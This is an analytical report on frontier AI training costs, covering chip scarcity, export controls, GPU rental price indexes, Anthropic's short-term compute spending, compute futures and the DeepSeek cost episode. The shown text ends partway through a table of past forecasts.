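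Scarcity may still have kept prices from falling faster. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025, a slow decline for a chip whose components cost far less. With more chips available, Nvidia might have had to cut its price sooner. It's unclear from this data whether scarcity had that effect, because Epoch AI uses one representative price for most chips and leaves out spot prices, so any extra that desperate buyers paid wouldn't appear.

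How early a developer can get new chips could affect its costs more than the general price level. In late 2025, Nvidia's newest Blackwell chip, the GB300, delivered 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. A developer who couldn't get the GB300 and bought H100s instead would have paid 130% more for the same computation, a much larger increase than a 38% price rise.

This episode is evidence about the cost of computation, not the total cost of training. There are too few reliable estimates of training costs to check whether they grew faster before mid-2024 than after.

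### Training under export controls

US export controls restrict which AI chips companies can sell to China, so Chinese developers face a shortage that their American competitors don't. Comparing the two groups is the closest thing to a natural experiment on scarcity, though an imperfect one.

The controls raised the price of computation. Computation on Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip for the Chinese market, cost roughly three times as much as on an H100, although Epoch AI warns that prices in restricted markets are especially uncertain. Even the H20 became hard to get, with sales falling from $4.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $0.2 billion in the third.

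Chinese developers also use far less compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that China's DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with 4×10^24 FLOP, and guesses, very speculatively, that OpenAI used ten times as much for its earlier reasoning model, o1.

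If the price of compute triples, a training run that uses a tenth as much compute costs about 30% as much. The total bill falls for any developer who gets less than a third of the compute it planned to use. Scarcity therefore seems to have raised the price of compute for Chinese developers but lowered the cost of their training runs, because the runs shrank by more than the price rose.

The weak point in this argument is that nobody knows what these companies would have trained without the controls. MiniMax and Z.ai have such small budgets that they might have trained modest models anyway, so comparing them with American developers doesn't separate the effect of scarce chips from that of scarce money. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad or smuggle them in, so the controls limit their access to chips less than they appear to. Parekh reports that new curbs are closing off remote access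 to Nvidia chips in South-East Asia.

Scarcity also gives developers a reason to use less compute. One way is distillation, or training on the outputs of a stronger model. Epoch AI guesses that this can reduce the compute needed for similar abilities several-fold, but not tenfold. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other techniques, outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training data. Such savings reduce the cost of catching up with the frontier more than the cost of advancing it. Developers with plenty of compute can copy many of these techniques and use the compute they save for a larger run.

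The export controls may have helped American developers get more chips. In December 2024, Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks of HBM to Chinese customers, worth about $1.4 billion. New US rules then stopped most of these sales, and by the second half of 2025 the four US designers were using nearly all the world's HBM. The trend baseline follows the most expensive training run anywhere, so a shortage that mainly affects Chinese developers could leave it unchanged or even raise it.

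## Do GPU rental prices track what frontier developers pay?

GPU rental prices are a fairly good guide to what a frontier developer pays for extra compute at short notice, but a poor guide to the average price it pays. Large developers normally get most of their compute from multi-year contracts, their own hardware, or chips that the main price indexes leave out. High rental prices still affect them when they need more compute than they have reserved. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, about half its compute expense that quarter.

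### What it has cost to rent an H100

SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, has tracked H100 rental prices since 2023 and publishes two series. One gives the range covering the middle half of the prices it collects for one-year contracts. The other, described in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, is a composite of prices across the market.

| Period | One-year contract, per GPU-hour | Composite, per GPU-hour |
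|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | – |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | – |
| Mid-November 2026 | – | $2.82 |

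During the 2023 shortage, the composite was more than twice the price of a one-year contract. Both series then fell for two years. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, cloud companies had plenty of spare GPUs in this period and competed on price. By October 2025, the composite had fallen 57% from its late-2023 level, and the midpoint of the one-year range had fallen 43%, to a low of $1.70.

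The one-year rental price of an H100 rose 38% in five months, reaching $2.35 by March 2026 and returning to its spring 2024 level. Most people in the industry had expected the price to keep falling as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived. On-demand capacity, which customers can rent without a commitment, sold out in February.

The longer history counts against using rents to predict training costs. Between early 2023 and July 2025, the one-year rental price of an H100 fell by nearly 40%, while the highest known cost of a training run rose from $40 million to $500 million. Developers used many more chip-hours, which far outweighed the fall in the price of each one.

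Prices for the B200, a Blackwell-generation chip, have swung more sharply. Tunguz's *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks* (2026) reports that the chip's spot price, in an index by the company Ornn, rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 in late April. (Spot rentals are usually cheaper than on-demand ones, but the provider can interrupt them.) For November, Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median advertised on-demand price of $7.99, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied price of $9.52 on the 28th. These figures come from different series, so they don't show that the price quadrupled between March and November.

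Even the recent direction of GPU rental prices is unclear. The Information reported falling prices in November, but EconoTimes recorded increases for the H100, H200 and B200 in the last full week of the month, and a 5.7% fall for the B300.

### Why the indexes disagree

The indexes measure different prices:

- **Listed prices** are the rates that cloud companies advertise. Sarı takes the median across providers, so a small company counts as much as a large one. In November 2026, the median for an H100 was $3.92 an hour on demand and $3.26 for reserved capacity. The index excludes negotiated contracts.
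- **Transaction prices** come from completed rentals. An index of H100 rentals from neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that specialise in GPUs, stood at $2.74 on 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Larger rentals count for more.
- **Survey prices** cover private contracts. SemiAnalysis polls more than 100 cloud companies, buyers and sellers each month for its one-year index and checks the answers against actual deals. It arranges some of those deals itself, which gives it first-hand prices but also a stake in the market.
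- **Composites** mix several kinds of price. SemiAnalysis calculates its composite every hour from cloud companies' and marketplaces' prices, and for the H100 it adds its survey data. The largest cloud companies count for more than neoclouds and marketplaces.

How soon rental prices change also depends on the length of the rental. A provider usually sets an on-demand price and changes it only when too many of its GPUs are idle or none are left. On-demand prices therefore tend to stay flat for months and then jump. One-year prices move sooner because a buyer and a seller negotiate each contract separately.

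SemiAnalysis' own two series disagreed about the start of the 2026 shortage:

| H100 price per hour | October 2025 | March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, midpoint of range | $1.70 | $2.35 | +38% |
| Composite | $2.84 | $2.80 | −1% |

A forecaster who followed only the composite would have missed the shortage. The reason isn't certain, because SemiAnalysis doesn't publish the composite's weights. The composite includes the survey data, so either other prices in it must have fallen or the survey must have little weight. Cloud companies may have left their advertised prices unchanged after selling out, since SemiAnalysis notes that these often adjust only after contract prices have moved. A safeguard against errors may also have contributed. It rejects any price that jumps implausibly far in one step, so it could reject some genuine increases during a shortage.

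The one-year index isn't always the better guide to a shortage, because it showed little sign of the one in late 2023. It stood at about $3 then, slightly lower than in the first half of the year, while the composite was at $6.62.

Indexes of listed prices can also mislead because the listings change from month to month and may include chips that nobody can rent. Suppose five providers advertise an H100 at $2.00, $2.50, $3.00, $3.50 and $4.00, which gives a median of $3.00. If the two cheapest sell out and remove their listings, the median rises to $3.50 although nobody has raised a price. If they leave the listings up, the median stays at $3.00 although nobody can rent at the two lowest prices. In Sarı's data for early November, providers marked only 30% of H100 listings and 15% of B200 listings as available. Many of the rest had an unknown status, so they had not necessarily sold out.

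Prices for the same chip also vary widely between providers. On-demand listings for the H200 ranged from $2.09 an hour at one small provider to $13.78 at Microsoft, partly because the listings cover different configurations. In spring 2026, some customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for spot B200s at Amazon, nearly three times the late-April price in Ornn's index.

These differences affect estimates of training cost. In mid-October, the neocloud transaction index stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while a separate sample of 36 advertised H100 rates had a median of $3.53. The earlier example of a run that needs 400 million GPU-hours would cost $1.1 billion at the transaction price and $1.4 billion at the advertised price. This 29% gap is nearly as large as the rise in one-year prices during the shortage.

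### Why a developer's average price is different

Frontier developers mostly rent in a part of the market that public indexes don't cover. AI developers dominate contracts of four to five years, according to SemiAnalysis. A typical deal is for a cluster of 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and some are larger. Neoclouds like these deals because one customer fills a whole site and the guaranteed income lets them borrow on good terms, so they can charge less per hour.

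Sarı's listings give some idea of how much a commitment can save. The median reserved price of an H100 was 17% below the median on-demand price in November. For the newer B300, it was 46% below, at $5.02 instead of $9.32. The comparison is rough because the two medians come from different groups of providers and the reserved prices combine contracts of different lengths. Frontier developers can probably negotiate larger discounts, since they buy far more than an ordinary customer.

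The hourly price also leaves out other contract terms. SemiAnalysis' figures for rentals of three months or longer assume the customer pays 25% in advance. During the 2026 shortage, cloud companies could demand larger prepayments and longer contracts as well as higher prices. A customer who accepted those terms paid more for scarcity than the index shows.

Sometimes a large cloud company rents compute from a neocloud and resells it to an AI developer. The neocloud can then borrow against its contract with a very safe customer, and the large cloud company keeps part of the revenue. The developer's price includes that share and may never appear in any index.

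Long contracts keep a developer's price steady, but not necessarily low. SemiAnalysis found that some customers were renewing H100 contracts in early 2026 at the same rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. Their price stayed the same while the one-year index fell by more than 40% and then recovered about half of that. Any who signed at around $3 in 2023 were still paying more than the market rate in March 2026.

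Contracts also protect fast-growing developers less than their length suggests. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, so roughly three-quarters of what it had at the end of the year was new. A developer growing that fast has little of its computing power under old contracts, so the average price it pays probably follows the market with a delay of months rather than years. The delay comes from booking ahead. By spring 2026, customers had already reserved all the capacity due to open before August or September.

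Developers that own their hardware are much less exposed to changes in rental prices. Google and Meta own most of their AI compute, and a rise in rents doesn't change what they paid for it. Their next purchase becomes more expensive only if chipmakers raise their prices too.

Even a developer that rents nearly everything may use few of the chips in the index. Forlini reports that Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, and has spent years building software that assigns each job to a suitable chip. Epoch AI estimated that one Amazon campus in Indiana held Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025, or about 40% of its central estimate of Anthropic's total compute. Anthropic calls Amazon its primary training provider, and their ten-year agreement covers up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity and several generations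 of Trainium.

The price of an H100 affects that agreement only indirectly. If H100s become expensive, Anthropic has fewer cheap alternatives, and Amazon can ask for a higher price when they next negotiate. Amazon advertises its chips as significantly cheaper than others, but neither company has published a price per chip-hour to compare with an index.

Newer Nvidia chips cause a similar problem. In Sarı's November listings, a B200 cost about twice as much per hour as an H100, so training on it was cheaper only if it did more than twice as much useful work per hour. Price gaps between chips can also change quickly. Ornn's index put the B200 only $0.28 an hour above the older H200 in November 2025, but $1.80 above it by late April 2026. For a developer renting B200s at spot prices, costs would have more than doubled in March and April, while the one-year H100 price rose by about 2%.

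Even so, the H100 index may stay relevant to training for some time. SemiAnalysis reported in spring 2026 that the newest systems were best for serving large models to customers, but that H100s could still offer the best value for training.

A hypothetical developer shows how these sources of compute combine. Suppose that it gets 60% of its chip-hours from multi-year contracts, 30% from its own hardware and 10% from short-term rentals:

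| Source | Share of chip-hours | Price in October 2025 | Price in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year contracts | 60% | $1.80 | $1.80 |
| Own hardware | 30% | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Short-term rentals | 10% | $1.70 | $2.35 |
| Average | 100% | $1.61 | $1.68 |

The index rises by 38% and the developer's average price by 4%.

### Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term compute

Anthropic's accounts contain the strongest evidence that scarcity can have a much larger effect. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo reports that Anthropic attributed the loss primarily to the $5.0 billion of higher-priced short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

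The donation charges were also a cause, since Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion without them. And the company had a reason to emphasise short-term compute, because a business about to sell shares would like investors to see high costs as temporary. But the $5.0 billion comes from a securities filing, and it is large enough to matter whatever Anthropic's motives were.

The filing doesn't give the premium that Anthropic paid over its multi-year price. The effect of any assumed premium is easy to work out:

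> rise in average price = total spending ÷ (multi-year spending + short-term spending ÷ (1 + premium)) − 1

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the quarter was $9.86 billion, so $5.0 billion was 51% of it. Suppose the premium was 50%:

1. The short-term compute would have cost $5.0 billion ÷ 1.5 = $3.33 billion at multi-year prices.
2. The other $4.86 billion stays the same, if all of it was for compute at multi-year prices.
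3. The whole quarter's compute would then have cost $8.20 billion.
4. Anthropic paid $9.86 billion, which is 20% more.

| Hypothetical premium | Extra cost in the quarter | Rise in average price |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1.0 billion | 11% |
| 50% | $1.7 billion | 20% |
| 100% | $2.5 billion | 34% |

Anthropic's margins offer two crude ways to judge which row is closest. Sacra calculates that revenue fell from 2.08 times compute expense in the second quarter to 1.72 times in the third. At the earlier ratio, the third quarter's compute would have cost $8.15 billion, or $1.7 billion less than it did. If the premium caused the whole difference, it was about 52%. That is probably too high, because Anthropic may also have expanded its research faster than its revenue, and its price cuts and discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million.

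The other comparison uses Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and the donation charges. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this margin fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of the short-term compute. Four percentage points of revenue is about $0.7 billion, which would imply a premium of 16%. That is probably too low, because other costs may have grown more slowly than revenue and offset part of the fall in margin. Anthropic also started renting from SpaceX in May, so the second quarter's margin may already include some expensive compute.

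Together, these estimates suggest that short-term supply raised Anthropic's average price by 7% to 21%. This range is rough because it depends on two comparisons that each assume nothing else changed.

Public rental indexes may not have captured the price that Anthropic paid. Anthropic and SpaceX privately negotiated a price for entire data-centre sites. At $1.25 billion a month, the contract would come to $3.75 billion a quarter, which is three-quarters of the $5.0 billion if Anthropic counts it as short-term. Epoch AI suspected in May that Anthropic was paying a large premium for it.

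Anthropic also doesn't disclose how much of the short-term compute it used for training. Most of it may have served customers, since Cape Fear Advisors describe it as what the company buys when demand exceeds its long-term capacity, but probably not all of it did. If Downing's estimate for the first half of the year still held, serving customers took less than a third of the quarter's compute expense, or under $3.3 billion, so at least $1.7 billion of the short-term compute went to research, training and other internal uses.

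If Anthropic reserved its cheaper long-term compute for training and served customers with short-term compute, the recorded cost of a training run would not change, even though the run would have forced Anthropic to rent elsewhere at a higher price. If it spread the short-term compute evenly across all its uses, a 50% premium would make each run 20% more expensive. The actual effect on recorded training costs could be anywhere from zero to 20%, or higher if training relied especially heavily on short-term compute.

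### From the next GPU-hour to the whole bill

Rental prices measure the cost of the next unit of compute. They affect a developer's total cost in proportion to its exposure, meaning the share of its compute that it buys at current short-term prices:

> change in average price ≈ exposure × change in short-term price

In the hypothetical mix above, exposure is 10% and a 38% rise in rents adds about 4% to the average price. Anthropic's exposure in the third quarter was far higher. With a premium of 50%, its short-term spending would have bought about 41% of its compute, and a further rise of 38% in short-term prices would have added 19% to its average price. (The increase is more than 41% of 38% because this compute already cost more than the rest.)

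Exposure also changes with the market. A developer needs short-term compute when demand exceeds its plans, and other developers often need more at the same time, so exposure tends to be highest when rents are high. When demand weakens, the developer can let these rentals expire and rely on its long-term contracts. A forecaster who uses exposure from a quiet year will therefore underestimate how much a shortage adds to the developer's costs.

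AI developers also contribute to the price movements. SemiAnalysis found that they had been supplementing their large clusters with rentals on contracts shorter than four years, and that they kept older H100s and H200s off the market by renewing their contracts. The one-year price may therefore be less useful for estimating what developers pay than for showing that they want more compute than they reserved. If so, rising rents would suggest larger training runs once the new capacity opens, unless developers need all of it to serve customers.

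High rents can also affect how a developer uses compute it has already paid for, because it could sublet part of a cluster, as some customers did in early 2026. The developer might therefore choose a smaller training run, even though its own price per hour hasn't changed. Rents could then predict the size of a run better than its recorded cost per GPU-hour does.

A 20% increase in a developer's average price equals less than two months of growth on the trend baseline. To predict even that increase, a forecaster would need to know the developer's exposure to short-term rental prices in advance. SemiAnalysis updates its composite rental price every hour, but Anthropic did not publish its short-term spending for the third quarter until 2 November, a month after the quarter ended.

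## Can futures and share prices predict the cost of compute?

There is no good evidence yet that futures or share prices can predict the cost of compute. The main compute futures haven't started trading, and prices in the small existing markets mostly match the current rental price. Share prices have a longer record, but the best-known fall linked to training costs, Nvidia's in January 2025, came just before a large rise in spending on training.

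### Where forward prices come from

A forward curve shows the prices that a market implies today for compute at a series of future dates. Silicon Data, a company that publishes GPU price indexes, launched one in April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The investment professionals' body CFA UK explains that Silicon Data derives it from rental contracts of different lengths. In simplified form, ignoring interest:

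> price in year two = 2 × two-year contract price − one-year contract price

Cloud companies give discounts to customers who commit for longer, so a price curve based on rental contracts will slope downwards even when nobody expects rents to fall, unless it is corrected for those discounts. For example, if a one-year rental costs $2.35 an hour and a two-year rental costs $2.20, the implied price for the second year is $2.05, which is 13% lower than for the first. The discount for committing to two years could account for the whole difference.

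Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, builds its forward curves from its own weekly and monthly contracts on GPU rents. According to Markets Media's *Kalshi Offers Compute Forward Curves*, the curves cover Nvidia's A100, H200 and B200 and reach up to a year ahead. Companies can use them as a reference when they negotiate future rents in private deals, whose terms outsiders rarely see.

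These prices come from markets with very little trading. Total trading in Kalshi's GPU markets had reached $4.4 million by late July 2026, according to Benzinga's *Kalshi's Nvidia Compute Markets Hit $4.4M* (2026). Anthropic spent more than a thousand times that amount on short-term compute in one quarter.

The same article gives the only direct test so far of a market forecast of GPU rental prices. The data company Allium looked at Kalshi's prices in six weekly B200 markets two days before they settled. They were a median 10% away from the final figure but within 2.2% of the rental price at the time, so assuming no change would have been about as accurate. Six markets are far too few to show how well such forecasts work, and anyone planning a training run needs to see much further ahead than two days.

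Polymarket, a rival of Kalshi, offers a longer test because its contracts on the B200's rental price settle at the end of December. Armani (2026), in *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals*, reports that the B200 rented for $6.17 an hour on 17 August and that traders saw a 65% chance of the price ending the year below $6.00 and a 5% chance of a fall below $3.50.

### The futures that haven't started trading

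A futures contract is a standardised forward agreement traded on an exchange. CME Group, the largest US futures exchange operator, planned to launch two on 5 October 2026, one for the H100 and one for the B200. Under CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip running for a month, and traders could buy contracts for each of the next 36 months. The two sides settle in cash based on Silicon Data's index of rental prices, instead of delivering compute.

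Suppose a developer buys an H100 contract at $2.50 an hour for a month two years away. If the index ends that month at $3.00, the developer receives 730 × $0.50 = $365, which offsets the higher rent on one chip. The developer would need about 548,000 contracts to fix the price of the hypothetical run of 400 million GPU-hours.

The launch depended on the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator, which has delayed it twice:

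- In August, the CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) noted that companies mostly set compute prices in private deals and that dominant suppliers might be able to manipulate them.
- On 21 September, the CFTC extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November, because the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026).
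- On 4 November, CME agreed to a further 60 days, on condition that no other regulated exchange could list a similar contract in the meantime. 金融界 reported a week later that trading could begin in early 2027 at the earliest.

According to Bautzer (2026), in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, has complained about the long review, given that Kalshi already offers a similar product. Intercontinental Exchange also announced GPU futures with the index company Ornn in May, and Nodal Exchange announced a contract with the data company Compute Desk in September, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026).

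The regulator's concern about manipulation also matters to forecasters, because if a few small rentals can move the index, a futures price predicts the index rather than what companies pay for compute. Andrawes Bahou, chief executive of Compute Desk, told the CFTC that someone would probably manipulate any index based on short-term rentals. His company sells a competing index, but Tomasz Piskorski, an economist at Columbia Business School, raised a similar worry about related companies trading with each other to create an impression of demand.

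### What a forward price contains

Even in a large and honest market, a forward price isn't a pure forecast. It combines the price that traders expect with a risk premium, which can be positive or negative:

> forward price = expected future price + risk premium

The premium depends on who most wants protection. Cloud companies with large debts may accept a low price to guarantee their income, which would push the forward price below the expected price. Developers who fear a shortage may push it above the expected price by paying extra for protection.

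Suppose an H100 rents for $2.35 today and the forward price for next year is $2.75. Traders expect a 17% rise if the forward price includes no premium, but only a 6% rise, to $2.50, if developers are paying a premium of 25 cents. A forecaster can't tell which is true from the forward price alone. Estimating the premium requires years of forward prices and the rents that followed, and compute has no such history yet.

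### Why electricity is a better comparison than oil

CME Group (2026) compares compute to oil, but traders can store oil, which ties its future price to its present one. Suppose oil costs $70 a barrel and storing a barrel for a year costs $7, including interest. If the one-year forward price were $90, a trader could buy a barrel now, sell it forward, store it and make $13. Traders would keep doing this until the profit disappeared, so the forward price can't stay far above $77. It can fall well below $70 when inventories are low, because nobody can deliver next year's oil today.

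An hour of compute that nobody uses is lost. A trader can't buy cheap GPU-hours in a quiet month and sell them during a shortage, so such trades can't stop the forward price from being double or half today's rent. Electricity is similar, because batteries can store only a little of what power stations produce. For this reason, *AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026) calls electricity the closest comparison for the tokens that AI models generate.

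A forward price for oil partly reflects today's price plus the cost of storage. Compute can't be stored, so its forward price can depend more on what traders expect about future supply and demand. But traders also can't make the storage-based trades that would correct a badly wrong price.

Investors can store chips, though not compute hours, and this creates a weaker link between today's market and tomorrow's. If forward rents are very high, an investor can buy GPUs and sell their future hours. An H100 costs roughly $52,000 with its share of the server and network, based on Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000 for the chip alone. Before running costs, renting it out all year would earn that back in about three years at $2 an hour, or a year and a half at $4. Such returns would attract investment, but new supply would arrive only once investors had found chips, a building and power, which can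 take much longer than filling an oil tank.

### What studies of oil and electricity found

Economists test futures prices for bias and for accuracy. To test for bias, they check whether the gap between the futures price and the current (spot) price matches the change that follows:

> actual price change = a + b × (futures price − spot price) + error

When actual price changes are regressed on the changes that futures predicted, futures are unbiased if the intercept, a, is 0 and the slope, b, is 1. Menzie Chinn and Olivier Coibion ran this test on energy, metals and farm products in *The Predictive Content of Commodity Futures* (2014). Energy and agricultural futures did fairly well, while metals failed most of the tests. Futures of all kinds had become worse at predicting prices since the early 2000s.

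An unbiased forecast can still be poor if its errors are large. Ron Alquist and Lutz Kilian's *What Do We Learn from the Price of Crude Oil Futures?* (2010) compared the average squared error of oil futures with that of a forecast that the price wouldn't change. The futures tended to be less accurate, because the gap between futures and spot prices fluctuated widely without reliably predicting where the spot price would go.

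This is discouraging for compute, since oil futures have far more trading and much better price data than GPU rentals. But a no-change forecast is especially hard to beat for a good that traders can store. If they expected oil to be much more expensive next year, they would buy it now and raise today's price.

Research on electricity has concentrated on the risk premium. Hendrik Bessembinder and Michael Lemmon (2002) modelled a market of risk-averse power producers and retailers, and concluded that forward prices are generally biased forecasts of spot prices. In their model, the premium falls when spot prices vary more, but rises when price spikes are more likely. Francis Longstaff and Ashley Wang (2004) compared hourly spot prices with day-ahead prices in a market in the eastern United States. They found significant premiums that varied through the day and were related to the risk of unexpected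 changes in demand and prices.

If compute behaves similarly, forward rents will tend to be too high when traders fear a shortage, which is when forecasters would most want to use them. But the comparison is limited because Longstaff and Wang studied forecasts one day ahead, while CME's contracts would run to three years. Electricity spikes also usually end within hours, whereas a shortage of compute can last for months.

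Running the same tests on compute will take years. If CME's contracts start trading in January 2027, the first one-year forecast can be checked in January 2028, and by January 2032 forecasters will have only five that don't overlap.

### A contract on an old chip

Unlike a kilowatt-hour, an H100-hour will be less useful in 2029 than it is today. Xing estimates that Nvidia brings out a new generation of chips every 18 to 24 months, so by the time CME's longest contracts settled, Nvidia would have replaced the chips they cover at least once. Nvidia's Rubin chips, which follow the Blackwell generation, were already on sale in autumn 2026. Developers will probably train their next frontier models on Rubin, other recent Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

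The rent for an old chip can fall just because better ones have arrived. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) assumes that obsolescence alone lowers rent by about 22% a year in the first phase after a successor's launch, though rising demand can easily outweigh this, as it did in the shortage of early 2026. A falling forward curve for the H100 could therefore mean that traders expect cheaper compute, or only that they expect H100s to be less useful.

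Old and new chips compete for some of the same work, which links their prices. If a new chip rents for $6 an hour and does five times as much training in that time as an H100, the H100 has to rent for about $1.20 an hour to compete. The link is loose, because large models may not run well on older chips and the newest chips can be hard to get. Performance also varies between chips of the same model. Transformer's *Will bets on price of compute help or harm AI economy* reports that Silicon Data found differences of up to 38% among rented Nvidia GPUs.

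### A price without a quantity

Even a perfect forecast of the price of compute would leave most of the uncertainty about the cost of a training run. Suppose that the hypothetical run, with its 400 million H100-hours at $2 each, is the largest of its year. Suppose also that a forecaster knows for certain that the same amount of computation will cost $0.90 in two years, roughly what Epoch AI's trend in performance per dollar implies. Epoch AI's interval for the growth of training compute is 4 to 6 times a year:

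| Growth in compute per year | H100-hours needed in two years | Price | Cost of largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 6.4 billion | $0.90 | $5.8 billion |
| 5× | 10 billion | $0.90 | $9.0 billion |
| 6× | 14.4 billion | $0.90 | $13.0 billion |

The highest cost is more than twice the lowest, although the price is the same in every row.

Supporters of compute futures hope the contracts will reveal quantities too. CME says they will "provide a window into future AI spending". The CFTC cites a similar argument from the economist Federico Bandi's *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing* (2026), that the price of compute carries information about both the cost of supplying it and the value of using it. But a forecaster can't separate the two with a forward rent any better than with a current one. That would also take data on chip production and developers' orders, which might make the futures price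 unnecessary.

### DeepSeek and Nvidia's shares

Share prices avoid some of these problems, since Nvidia's profits depend on how many chips it sells as well as on their price. In late December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model called DeepSeek-V3 and reported that training it had cost only $5.576 million. Its technical report multiplied the hours used by an assumed rent of $2 per H800-hour:

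| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The figure is plausible. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3×10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Doing that in 2.788 million H800 hours requires about 33% of the chip's peak 16-bit speed, which is within the range Denain and Wu assume.

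But the figure covers only the final run. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. If the final run took the same share of R&D compute as final runs did at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, DeepSeek's total R&D compute would have cost roughly $25 million to $58 million. The figure also excludes salaries and the purchase of the cluster. At an illustrative $30,000 each, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips alone would have cost about $61 million.

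On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and the low training cost drew worldwide attention. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day, cutting its market value by about $590 billion, the largest one-day loss for any US company up to then. Many investors had concluded that if developers could train a strong model so cheaply, they would need far fewer expensive chips.

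Part of the mistake was comparing the cost of one final training run with the billions that American companies were spending on whole data centres. DeepSeek's result was also closer to the existing trend than it seemed. At Epoch AI's assumed rates of progress, threefold a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold for hardware, the cost of matching GPT-4 should have fallen about twelvefold by the time V3 appeared. GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million by the amortised method and perhaps twice that at cloud prices, so a similar model should have cost $3 million to $7 million. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, which put it somewhat ahead of this trend, but by less than a factor of ten.

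The larger mistake was assuming that developers would save the money instead of using it to train better models. Transformer connects this to Jevons' paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who observed that England burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient.

Spending on training kept rising after Nvidia's share price fell. Grok 4, released less than six months later, cost about $500 million to train, or 90 times DeepSeek's figure. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute grew by more than half in 2025. Extending the older trend of 2.4 times a year from GPT-4 would have predicted a training run costing about $310 million by July 2025. That forecast was already too low, and reducing it because of Nvidia's share price would have made it less accurate.

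One episode can't show that share prices never help with forecasting, and spending might have grown even faster without DeepSeek. Nvidia's shares could also have fallen for reasons that have little to do with the size of training runs, such as lower expected profit margins or stronger competition from other chips. Either would reduce Nvidia's value while making compute cheaper for developers.

Forced selling can also make share prices misleading. In July 2026, South Korea's main share index fell a record 33%, led by the memory makers SK Hynix and Samsung, according to Armani. That month, an AI investment fund that had borrowed heavily had to sell most of its shares. High-bandwidth memory remained scarce, and Anthropic's compute expense rose sharply that quarter. A forecaster who took the fall to mean weaker demand for compute would have been wrong again, at least about the following months.

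A long fall in share prices could still reduce training costs by making it harder for hyperscalers and developers to raise money. Even then, the amount they raise would be a more direct signal of those costs than daily changes in their share prices.

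## How accurate have past forecasts been?

Forecasts of the cost of the largest training run have ranged from nearly right to wrong by a factor of 20 or more. The most accurate forecast for 2025 came from a researcher who started with past growth in spending and adjusted it by judgement. Among the market signals, only spending on AI chips would have predicted costs as accurately as simply assuming that they triple every year, and only if the forecaster had known in advance how much buyers would spend.

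### Ten forecasts of training cost

The best available estimate to compare with forecasts for 2025 is $500 million for Grok 4. For 2024, it is the estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and so must have trained mostly in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 cost anywhere between $130 million and $1.2 billion, based on assumptions about its chips, training duration and rental price.

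The forecasters had very different information. Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy projected spending as part of her 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the economy. Superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) answered a similar question in a 2022 tournament, and Hadshar compares their answers with Cotra's in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) asked how long developers could afford the growth in compute seen since 2012. Meyer (2024) reports earlier predictions by Dario Amodei and Lennart Heim in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*.

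| Forecaster | Date | Basis | Forecast | Outcome so far | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | Judgement of what companies would pay | $1 billion run in 2025 | $500 million | 2× too high |
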